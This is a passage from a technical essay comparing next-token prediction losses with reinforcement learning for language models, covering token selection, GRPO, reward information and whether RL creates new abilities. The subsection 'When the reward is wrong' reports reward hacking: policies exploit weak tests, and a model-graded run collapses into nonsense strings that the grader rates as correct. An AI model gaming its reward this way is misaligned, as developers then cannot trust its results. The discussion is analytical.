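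Most of the improvement probably came from the curated text, though. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the ordinary web pages instead, their best version of the method raised TinyLlama's GSM8K score only from 6.3% to 7.1%. TinyLlama's average over six tests rose from 21.5% to 24.8%. So filtering out noise helps a little, but the method works much better when the reference model is trained on text that someone has already selected for its resemblance to the target task.

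The advantage also shrank after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, and without tools, the version of Mistral-7B trained on selected tokens led the other version by 8.8 points on MATH. After both were fine-tuned on the same 69,000 worked examples, which taught them to use tools, the lead was 3.4 points (51.8% to 48.4%). Evidently, a model can learn some of what it gains from token selection through later ordinary training on good examples.

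Ignoring a given share of the tokens saves a smaller share of the computing power, because the model still has to process the whole text. The developer also has to train the reference model and run it over all the training data. If the reference model is as large as the main one, that run takes about a third as much computing power as training on the same text, because it doesn't compute gradients.

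*ESLM* (2025) argues that reference models are expensive to train and may not generalise well, so it instead selects "high-risk" tokens using the model's own predictions. This removes the need for curated text, but the model's uncertainty alone can't distinguish an unguessable surname from a comparison sign that the model could learn to predict.

### Cross-entropy as a reward

Wu and colleagues, who work at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, change the loss by first rewriting it as a kind of RL. Imagine that the model samples one next token and then receives

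reward = 1/*p* if the token matches the text, and 0 if it doesn't

where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Training on this reward has the same average effect as training on cross-entropy. A correct token with a probability of 1% would match only once in a hundred tries, but it would then earn a reward of 100, so the rarity of the match and the size of the reward cancel. With a flat reward of 1 for every match, the push towards that token would be a hundred times weaker.

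A strength of cross-entropy is that it teaches a model to write tokens it would almost never produce on its own, because the text supplies them. RL with a flat reward can reinforce the right token only after the model happens to produce it.

Wu and colleagues then change the reward for a correct token to

reward = (1/*p*)^((1 − *p*)^β)

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. A negative β raises the reward and concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer tokens, and a positive β does the opposite. The changes are fairly mild at the tested values. At β = −0.25, a correct token counts up to 14% more than under cross-entropy, with the largest increase when the model gives that token a probability slightly above 50%. At β = 0.5, it counts up to 19% less. A separate version keeps β at 0 and gives a reward of −0.1 to every wrong token outside the model's 100 most probable choices.

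They trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, then on another 100 billion with more reasoning material, and finally with RL on mathematics. The two larger models used only part of their parameters for each token, about 0.5 billion of 10 billion and 1 billion of 20 billion. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests after 1,000 steps of RL, with 128 attempts at each problem.

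| Model size (parameters) | Cross-entropy | β = −0.25 | β = 0.5 | Penalty on unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 20.5% | 21.3% | 21.4% | 21.2% |
| 10 billion | 14.4% | 16.2% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| 20 billion | 34.8% | 36.1% | 32.4% | 36.0% |

The concentrated setting and the penalty on unlikely tokens both did better than cross-entropy at all three sizes, usually by one or two points. Wu and colleagues found that the spread-out setting soon lost its variety during RL and its answers became much shorter, although many people would expect more varied outputs to help by giving the model more to explore.

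The evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. The paper says the concentrated setting consistently beat the spread-out one, but the two had almost the same average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model. The 36.1% for the largest model is less certain than the other figures because its results on one test are an exact copy of the 10-billion-parameter model's. The paper gives only one result for each setting, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

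Even so, the largest models differed by almost four points after identical RL. This difference would not have been visible in a loss curve, because perplexity ended at similar levels under all the settings. One base model can therefore be a better starting point for RL than another with about the same average loss.

The new reward takes almost no extra compute because it uses probabilities the model has already produced. But it applies the same rule to every token, so a name and a comparison sign with the same probability get the same reward. The method therefore doesn't help the model find decisive tokens.

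### Predicting further ahead

Multi-token prediction makes some choices count for more without anyone having to identify them. Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta tested it on language models in 2024. At each position, the model predicts several upcoming tokens using only the text so far. With four tokens, the loss at one position is

−log *p*(1st token ahead) − log *p*(2nd) − log *p*(3rd) − log *p*(4th)

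A shared network processes the text, and a separate output layer makes each of the four predictions.

Gloeckle and colleagues argue that this emphasises choices that determine what follows. Suppose a program's author picks one of two methods, and the next several tokens follow from that choice. At the position just before the choice, all four predictions depend on it. At the three positions before that, three, two and then one of the predictions do, so the choice affects ten terms of the loss. A token with no influence on the rest of the text appears in only four, one for each position from which the model predicts it. Relative to ordinary training, the choice therefore counts two and a half times as much.

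Adding output layers that predict later tokens doesn't change the ideal next-token prediction, unlike weighting particular next tokens. The next-token output layer is still trained with cross-entropy, and the other output layers influence it only by changing what the shared network learns. Predicting further ahead helps with the star graph because the model has to predict later nodes before it has seen the correct first one.

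The main limitation is that a four-token window connects a choice only to its immediate consequences, while a design decision in a large program may not cause trouble until hundreds of lines later. But the further ahead the model has to predict, the more of its loss comes from details that nobody could foresee.

Developers have used the method in some later models. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from December 2024, learned to predict one additional token at each position. Its developers wanted to speed up text generation as well as improve ability. A model can use its extra predictions as a draft of the next few tokens and check them all in one step, which is faster. Developers who don't need the speed can discard the additional output layers after training, so the main drawback is the computation those layers require during training.

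### Reasoning before the prediction

In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts each token in one pass through its network. One pass may not be enough for a token that depends on several steps of reasoning, such as the first node in the star graph. In 2025 several groups used RL to train models to write out their reasoning before predicting a token of ordinary text.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, by Qingxiu Dong and colleagues, the model reads part of a document, reasons, and then guesses how the text continues. It gets a reward of 1 if its guess matches the document and 0 if it doesn't. The document supplies the answer, so nobody has to write questions or grade responses. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, point out that the name is misleading, because the method started from a model that could already follow instructions and reason.

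NVIDIA's RLP, also from 2025, rewards the reasoning for making the correct token more probable:

reward = log *p*(correct token, with the reasoning) − log *p*(correct token, without it)

A slowly updated copy of the model makes the prediction without reasoning. The reward is 0.64 if reasoning raises the probability of the correct comparison sign from 0.5 to 0.95, and −0.69 if it lowers the probability to 0.25.

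A model earns the most from the matching reward by always guessing the most likely token, even if that token comes next only 60% of the time. NVIDIA's reward, like ordinary cross-entropy, is highest on average when the model reports the true probabilities. It also gives credit for partial progress, like the early progress on addition that Amodei described. Reasoning that raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand earns a reward of 6.9, while the matching reward would still almost always be zero.

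Tian and colleagues use the matching reward, but only on selected tokens. They sort tokens into easy, medium and hard by entropy, and train on more of the hard ones as the model improves. For each selected token, the model writes a group of responses, and the training compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of this response − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

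Suppose two of eight responses predict the right token. With the matching reward alone, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the two correct responses more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the token. Cross-entropy gives its strongest training signal in that situation, because the gradient for a token with very low predicted probability is close to −1.

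Tian and colleagues keep ordinary next-token prediction for the other tokens and add the two losses. They say that using only the difficult tokens, as Reinforcement Pre-Training does, wastes most of the information in the text.

The main drawback of all these methods is the amount of computation they need. If a model writes eight 500-token responses before learning from one token of text, it has to generate 4,000 tokens, whereas ordinary training would process that one token once. Applying the method to only the five decisive tokens in the 1,000-token program would mean generating 20,000 tokens, 20 times the program's length, and applying it to every token would mean generating four million.

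Tian and colleagues shorten the reasoning by adding a reward for keeping to a length limit, which they tighten during training. The reward is highest when the reasoning exactly fills the limit, and falls to zero when the reasoning is empty or more than twice the limit. They report using 21% of the reasoning length of earlier methods and improving performance at predicting text by up to 64.91%. Further training on mathematics gave improvements of up to 18.76%. These are best-case results, and at 21% of the length, the five decisive tokens in the example would still require about 4,200 generated tokens.

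The choice of tokens is also a weak point. Tian and colleagues want to apply RL to the tokens that matter most for reasoning, but they use entropy to find them. A surname can have high entropy too, and the model could reason for 500 tokens without getting any closer to predicting it.

### Losses from logical rules

All of these methods judge a model by how well it predicts text that someone has written. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, also consider how a model's predictions should relate to one another. For example, a model that completes "When driving, it is not safe to drink" with "alcohol" should not give "alcohol" a high probability when "not" is removed. Next-token prediction doesn't include this rule explicitly, so the model has to infer it from examples.

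They write such a rule as a logical formula and calculate the probability that the model's predictions satisfy it. The semantic loss, an idea from earlier research, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose two sentences mean the same thing, and the model treats a word as a valid ending with probability *a* in one and *b* in the other. The probability that both predictions agree is

*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

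If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the rule holds with probability 0.26 and the loss is 1.35. If both are 0.9, the rule holds with probability 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The loss is also 0.20 if both are 0.1, so a model can satisfy the rule by being consistently wrong.

Ordinary cross-entropy is a special case of this loss, in which the formula requires every token in the text to be a correct prediction. The formula's probability is therefore the product of the tokens' probabilities. Richardson and colleagues suggest that this formula works so well because it is hard to satisfy by chance. If each prediction were equally likely to be true or false, a 20-token sentence would satisfy it about once in a million tries, whereas the rule about two sentences would hold half the time.

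Richardson and colleagues use these rules to test models but leave open whether training on them would work better than cross-entropy. Current base models did poorly on rules about negation and consistency, and larger models satisfied some rules less often than smaller ones. This is worrying for anyone relying on scale to fix such errors, although it concerns particular rules and not reasoning in general. Someone would also have to write the rules for such a loss, and it is hard to imagine a set that covers the decisive choices in research or software design.

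### Why plain cross-entropy has lasted

Cross-entropy lets developers avoid deciding which tokens matter. If they train on selected tokens instead, the selection depends on the text used to train the reference model. If that text is all mathematics, a token important for medicine or law may get a low score and drop out of the loss. A developer who wants a general model would need reference text for every kind of work, including work that few people have written about. Developers can get some of the same benefit by adding code or mathematics to the training data, or by rewarding finished answers with RL after pretraining.

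It is also unclear whether the gains would hold in much larger models. Lin and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and started from pretrained ones. The largest model in *Diversity or Precision?* used about a billion parameters per token. Since loss weights matter only when size, data or training time is limited, their benefit should probably shrink as all three grow.

Research on filtering whole documents supports the same conclusion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models benefit even from supposedly poor text if they train for long enough, although such text does harm at low compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best filter becomes less strict as models get bigger. Larger models seem better able to learn what is useful from a document and ignore the rest, which would reduce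 the need for filtering.

However, the effect of filtering can also grow with scale when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical material from the training data. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents at every scale, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with more compute. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Scale can make up for a low weight on a token more easily than for a weight of zero on a whole subject. A developer who discards 40% of tokens because they seem unhelpful for mathematics risks losing other abilities, and the damage could get worse as the model grows.

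Lin and colleagues report that their method reached the accuracy of ordinary training five to ten times faster. Even a small part of that speedup would be worth a great deal of money if it held for the largest models, so leading companies have a strong reason to try the method. They publish little about how they train their models, and some may already weight tokens unequally.

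## What reinforcement learning rewards that prediction does not

Reinforcement learning on task outcomes needs a task and a way to check the model's own answers, but it doesn't need text in which somebody has made the right choice. Training a model on prediction still needs such text, however the loss is changed.

### How the training works

For the 1,000-token program, one round of training could go like this:

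1. The model writes 32 versions of the program, sampling each token according to its probabilities.
2. A set of tests runs on each version. A version that passes gets a reward of 1, and a version that fails gets 0.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It raises the probability of every token in the versions that scored above average, and lowers the probability of every token in the others.

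*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes rewards for mathematics that come from rule-based programs such as Math-Verify, which check the model's output against a reference answer.

The basic method is the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL term for the model's probabilities). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write it in this form:

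∇*J* = average over sampled answers of [*R*(*y*) × Σ_*t* ∇log π(*y*_*t* | *x*, earlier tokens)]

Here *x* is the task, *y* is an answer the model sampled, *y*_*t* is its *t*-th token and *R*(*y*) is its reward. π is the probability the model gave that token, and changing the parameters in the direction ∇log π makes the token more probable. *J* is the expected reward, so following ∇*J* makes successful answers more likely.

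Cross-entropy training uses the same sum, except that people wrote the answers and *R* is always 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes several training methods as one formula of this kind. The methods differ in where the answers come from and how much weight each token gets.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced a widely used version of RL called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task, the model samples *G* answers. The advantage of answer *i*, written *A*_*i*, is the one that Tian and colleagues also use: the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training maximises the average, over tasks, of

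(1/*G*) Σ_*i* (1/*n*_*i*) Σ_*t* { min[*r* × *A*_*i*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*_*i*] − β × *D* }

The number of tokens in answer *i* is *n*_*i*. For each token, *r* is its current probability under the model divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which prevents large changes in one round. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding a higher probability for a token in a successful answer once that probability has risen by 20%. *D* is the model's divergence from a reference copy, usually the model before RL, and β sets the penalty for this divergence.

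If only one of the 32 programs passes, every token in it gets an advantage of 5.6, and every token in the failed programs gets −0.18. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per task than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the rest of its group. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 school and competition questions. Its 7-billion-parameter model also improved on benchmarks that were not used in the RL.

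### Harmless wording and decisive tokens

Suppose half of the sampled programs call a variable "total" and the other half call it "sum". If the name makes no difference, 3.1% of the programs pass with either name, the same as the overall average. Over many samples, the updates to the two names' probabilities cancel, so RL doesn't change the model's preference. Training on cross-entropy would keep adjusting the two probabilities until they matched how often programmers use each name.

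The five decisive comparison signs are different because a program with any of them wrong never passes. If one sign is right, the program passes only when the other four are too, which happens 6.3% of the time. The right sign therefore scores 3.1 percentage points above the average, and the wrong sign scores 3.1 points below it. RL weights a choice by how much it changes the chance of success, which Amodei complained that the prediction loss doesn't do. RL also doesn't require anyone to identify the decisive tokens in advance.

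Morris and colleagues make the same argument more generally. In reinforcement learning, the features of a sample that affect the reward are correlated with it, and the effects of other features cancel out as the model draws new samples. An example solution has no reward attached to its parts, so a model trained to predict it has to learn both the useful steps and the incidental details.

### What RL needs from prediction

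If a program has five decisive tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, about one program in 32 passes. A group of 32 programs then has a 64% chance of containing at least one that passes. With 20 such tokens, about one program in a million passes, so a group of 32 almost never contains one that passes, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

Better prediction can make RL work again. If pretraining raises the probability at each of the 20 tokens from 0.5 to 0.84, the success rate returns to about 3%. That change lowers the program's average loss by only 0.010 nats. This may be one reason further pretraining still helps, even though RL produces most of the visible progress.

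Developers also use mid-training to prepare models for RL. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that ordinary web text contains few examples of a system carrying out a long task by itself. Developers therefore continue next-token prediction on text that resembles the behaviour they want, until the model succeeds often enough for RL to begin.

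Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a case where prediction alone stalls and adding RL leads to success. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples worked through the string bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, a model that always picked its most likely token still did no better than guessing. It had learned to do the working correctly, but it usually gave only an answer, as most of its examples did, and that answer was a guess.

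RL then brought accuracy to 100% almost immediately. Long answers were always right and short ones were right half the time, so training only on correct answers doubles the odds of a long answer in each round. One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold of about one third where a model that always picks its most likely token starts to work through the string. Tsilivis and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that this training succeeds as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare in the length of the string. They also found that RL could fail if it started too early in pretraining.

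The transformers were large enough for the task but stalled because they had too few examples. On strings of 11 or 12 bits, prediction alone eventually succeeded. More training would close the gap at 50 bits too, but it would take an unreasonable amount.

### How much information a reward carries

When only 3.1% of attempts pass, a failure is no surprise and reveals almost nothing. If *p* is the chance of passing, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

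−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

This comes to 0.2 bits for the whole 1,000-token program, compared with a maximum of 1 bit at a success rate of 50%. With 20 decisive tokens, each with a 0.5 probability of being correct, the total falls to 0.00002 bits.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that RL is like "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work on an answer for a minute, but training gets only a single number from it. Karpathy called RL terrible, though he thought the imitation methods before it were much worse.

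Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that prediction offers at most 16 bits of information per token early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. When a model reasons for more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward, RL offers less than 0.0001 bits per token. An attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or two may run to a million tokens, which makes the difference on the order of a million-fold. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit for each of the 5.3 million attempts DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from, for a total of 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, over the entire run.

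Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that much of what a model learns from prediction is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. If the training text contained a correct version of the 1,000-token program, its 899 nats of loss would amount to about 1,300 bits, some 6,500 times what one RL attempt supplies. But only 5 of those bits concern the decisive tokens, which is 25 times what one RL attempt supplies.

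*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* uses this distinction to reply to Ord, arguing that although RL supplies very few bits, all of them concern the task. The post adds that RL often improves a model within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which would be far too few in pretraining.

Experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest that RL can greatly improve a pretrained model by changing very little. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters, and trained only 13 additional numbers, totalling 26 bytes. On the school problems in GSM8K, RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, whereas supervised training on example solutions raised it only to 83%. Some of RL's gain may come from learning how to present an answer, because the same model scored 88.2% before this training in another set-up in the paper. But the average over six mathematics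 tests also rose, from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after RL on all the parameters.

When RL uses fresh samples and rewards of 1 and 0, failed answers contribute nothing to the policy-gradient sum, and what remains is supervised training on the model's own successful answers. This makes the blog post less convincing when it attributes RL's advantage over such training to the noise from predicting every token. The advantage must come from something else, such as making failed answers less likely or always using fresh samples. *DeepSeekMath* supports the second explanation. Training on successes from the current model clearly outperformed training on successes saved from the starting model, and the difference grew as training went on.

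Ord worries most about breadth, because he expects RL to bring deep skill at the tasks developers choose but fewer unexpected abilities. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so progress on one benchmark used to come with progress in other areas.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a separate analysis of OpenAI's published results, Ord estimates that RL typically needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are limited and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. A shortage of information could explain such poor returns only if it got worse during training, which happens if harder tasks require longer answers. A fixed shortage would multiply the compute needed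 for every improvement by the same factor.

### One reward for a thousand tokens

A successful program's reward goes to all 1,000 of its tokens, although only five determined the result. In a group with one success, training makes the variable name in that program more likely, as well as its comparison signs. Karpathy makes the same complaint about mathematics. If 3 of 100 attempts reach the right answer, training reinforces everything in those three, including any wrong turns. RL researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which steps deserve the reward.

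These accidents cancel over many samples, just as unpredictable wording does in pretraining. The table compares RL with pretraining in the earlier unfavourable case, where every token pushes on the same number inside the network. It shows how many programs are needed before the steady push from the decisive tokens equals the random push from all the others. In RL, the steady push from one decisive token is the chance that the whole program passes, multiplied by the probability the model gives to the wrong choice. The random push is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards.

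| Decisive tokens | Prediction: correct programs to read | RL: programs to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at a probability of 0.5 | 2 or 3 | 2.6 million |
| 5 at a probability of 0.5 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 5 at a probability of 0.95 | 4,000 | 1,200 |

With these invented numbers, a model learns much faster from prediction while it usually fails, but needs fewer programs with RL once it usually succeeds. This fits developers' practice of pretraining first and using RL afterwards. Sampling a program takes more compute than reading one, so the table somewhat overstates RL's efficiency. But prediction needs correct programs that somebody has already written.

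Estimating the chance of success at every token can assign credit more precisely. If the estimate falls from 50% to zero at a wrong comparison sign, the method attributes the failure to that sign. Pivotal token search measures the same thing by repeated sampling. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older RL method, trains a second network to make these estimates. DeepSeek left this network out of GRPO because it is typically about as large as the model itself. Training the network to be accurate at every token is also hard when only the last token receives a reward.

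Process rewards score each step of a solution instead of only the result. In DeepSeek's version, a separate model scores the steps, and a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have standardised scores of 1, 1 and −1, their tokens get advantages of 1, 0 and −1, so the first step keeps some credit despite the mistake in the third. A final answer can be checked just by comparing it with the correct one, but Karpathy says the difficulty with partial solutions is finding an automatic way to decide how much they are worth.

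### Checkable and repeatable tasks

Programming and mathematics suit RL because a test or a reference answer can show whether an attempt succeeded. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy contrasts these fields with writing, which is much harder to judge.

Patel argues in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that tasks must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt them in parallel from the same starting point. AI systems have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though anyone can check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. He acknowledges other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

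Building practice environments has become a large business. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a data supplier to AI companies, involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, trainers have to reproduce almost every step a customer might take. Chetan Rane, who runs this work at Scale, says models generalise somewhat beyond the tasks they practise, but with "fundamental limitations". Scale earns money from these environments, so it benefits if models need a new one for every kind of work.

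Much research takes a long time to repeat and is hard to check. A month-long project that either succeeds or fails provides at most one bit of information. Amodei's argument is most plausible for this kind of work, where a few rare choices determine the outcome, but this is also where the remedy he proposed is hardest to apply. Mathematics is a partial exception, because software can check a formal proof in much less time than it takes to find one.

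### When the reward is wrong

RL reinforces any output that passes the check, whether or not the developer wanted it. If no test runs a loop to the last item of a list, a program with the wrong comparison operator can pass, and RL will reinforce the wrong operator as readily as the right one.

The risk is greater when another neural network assigns the reward. Karpathy describes an experiment in which a language model graded solutions to math problems. The rewards suddenly jumped to a perfect score, but the solutions had become nonsense. They began sensibly and then turned into strings such as "dhdhdhdh", which the grader rated as certainly correct. A developer can train the grader to reject that string, but Karpathy expects RL to find others. He thinks such a grader may work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for hundreds.

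The rewards from human judgement that Amodei mentioned have a similar weakness. People usually compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. RL then maximises the reward model's score. In Constitutional AI, a model judges the answers using written principles. These methods extend RL to advice, essays and other work that no test can check. But the reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the answers, and *DeepSeekMath* describes repeatedly retraining it on new ones to correct for this. A judge also has to notice the decisive choice. A reader who overlooks the wrong comparison sign will approve the program, and may prefer it to a correct one with worse comments.

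RL can also narrow the range of answers. Suppose a model can produce two algorithms for a task, one of which passes 90% of the time and the other 80%. The reward has no term for variety, so training keeps moving probability towards the first. The second may almost disappear, even if it is the only one that works on some harder task. The penalty for moving away from the reference copy slows this down.

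Karpathy says that finished models lack variety, and that ChatGPT has only about three jokes. He doesn't blame RL in particular, and he thinks most tasks people give to models don't require variety. But RL does, because if all 32 sampled programs make the same choices, they get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce.

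## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings them out

RL can only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes produces, which suggests that an RL-trained model can't do much that its base model couldn't. Pachocki's view that RL draws out latent abilities fits this better than Kaplan's view that it teaches new ones. Settling their disagreement would help show whether next-token prediction had already taught the abilities seen after RL or had left some out.

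### How rare an ability can be before it counts as missing

Researchers usually run this test by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table applies this to programs like the 1,000-token example, with a probability of 0.5 at each decisive token.

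| Decisive tokens | Chance per attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 64% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 63% | about 100% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.1% | 61% |

A language model normally gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability. With unlimited attempts, any base model would therefore solve every problem, as would a program that picked tokens at random. So whether an ability is new depends on the number of attempts allowed. An ability is new at *k* attempts if the base model would usually fail to find a valid solution in *k* tries and the RL-trained model would usually succeed. By this definition, a model that learns to write the 20-token program has a new ability at 1,024 attempts but not at ten million.

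Even if RL only brought out existing abilities, the prediction loss could still be a limitation. Amodei suspected that prediction leaves decisive tokens too poorly predicted, and a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts fits that description. Such a finding would rule out only the stronger claim that models learn nothing about those tokens from prediction.

### Base models that catch up

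The best-known evidence for Pachocki's side is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

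Yue and colleagues also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through RL on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
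| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These trends can occur together because the two scores depend on different problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average score is 15.5% with one attempt per problem and 96% with 256. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but the average can't exceed 50% with any number of attempts.

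A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one group of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

Lucky guessing probably doesn't explain the result, although a model with hundreds of attempts can get lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, though that is a very small sample. The overall pattern was the same in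 programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

The base model's lead is less consistent than the main finding suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, allowing 256 attempts per problem. Models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model on the 821 competition problems, and all six did on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems. The margins were at most six problems, so these are effectively ties. The clearest loss in the table came with longer training, when the RL-trained model fell more than five points behind the base model.

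A more serious objection is that the training may have been too short. The run in the table lasted 450 steps and sampled eight answers per problem. Sampling 32 answers instead slightly improved the results at large *k*, but the base model still did better once *k* was large enough. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a much larger RL run could surpass the base model. They suspect that exploration is the obstacle, because most answers unlike those the base model usually produces are nonsense and earn no reward.

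Distillation did improve on the base model at every number of attempts. In this case, DeepSeek had used next-token prediction to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long worked answers written by its much stronger model R1. A base model's limits are therefore not necessarily limits of next-token prediction, since training with the same objective gave better results when the text was better. But RL had helped to produce R1, so its worked answers were not text that people would have written anyway.

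### Longer training and rarer successes

In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published the main reply, ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, and took steps to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. They reported improvements even on tasks where the base model had scored zero. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run took 16,000 GPU-hours and uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

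A base model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%, and a long RL run could find and reinforce those rare successes. ProRL is good evidence that RL can add abilities that the base model doesn't show within the number of attempts tested. Whether the base model already had them in some weaker sense depends on how many more attempts it is allowed.

Later work found both patterns in the same models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. The trained model usually did better than the base model on one attempt and worse on 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on a task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, RL raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the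 training also reversed the direction of the change at 1,024 attempts on one programming benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues then looked at how the models solved problems. They sampled 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to group the answers by strategy. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's 16 answers used a faster method, binary search.

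Sixteen samples are too few to show that binary search was new. A strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that RL can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has. If RL raises a valid strategy's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts goes from about 10% to nearly 100%. If RL instead lowers the probability from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the model seems to lose an ability.

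Some evidence for the elicitation view comes from easy cases. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 study, examined 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always picked its most likely token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single sample, so they are a poor test of whether RL adds new abilities. The study attributes most of the gain from short RL to formatting, and finds that longer training modestly improves reasoning.

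*Select and Improve* (2026) used artificial problems to control which strategies models had seen before RL. Some had seen only forward reasoning, some only backward reasoning, and some both. RL helped the single-method models extend their method from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine, but they didn't learn the other method. Their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward. Models that had seen both did better, because RL could teach them which method suited which problem.

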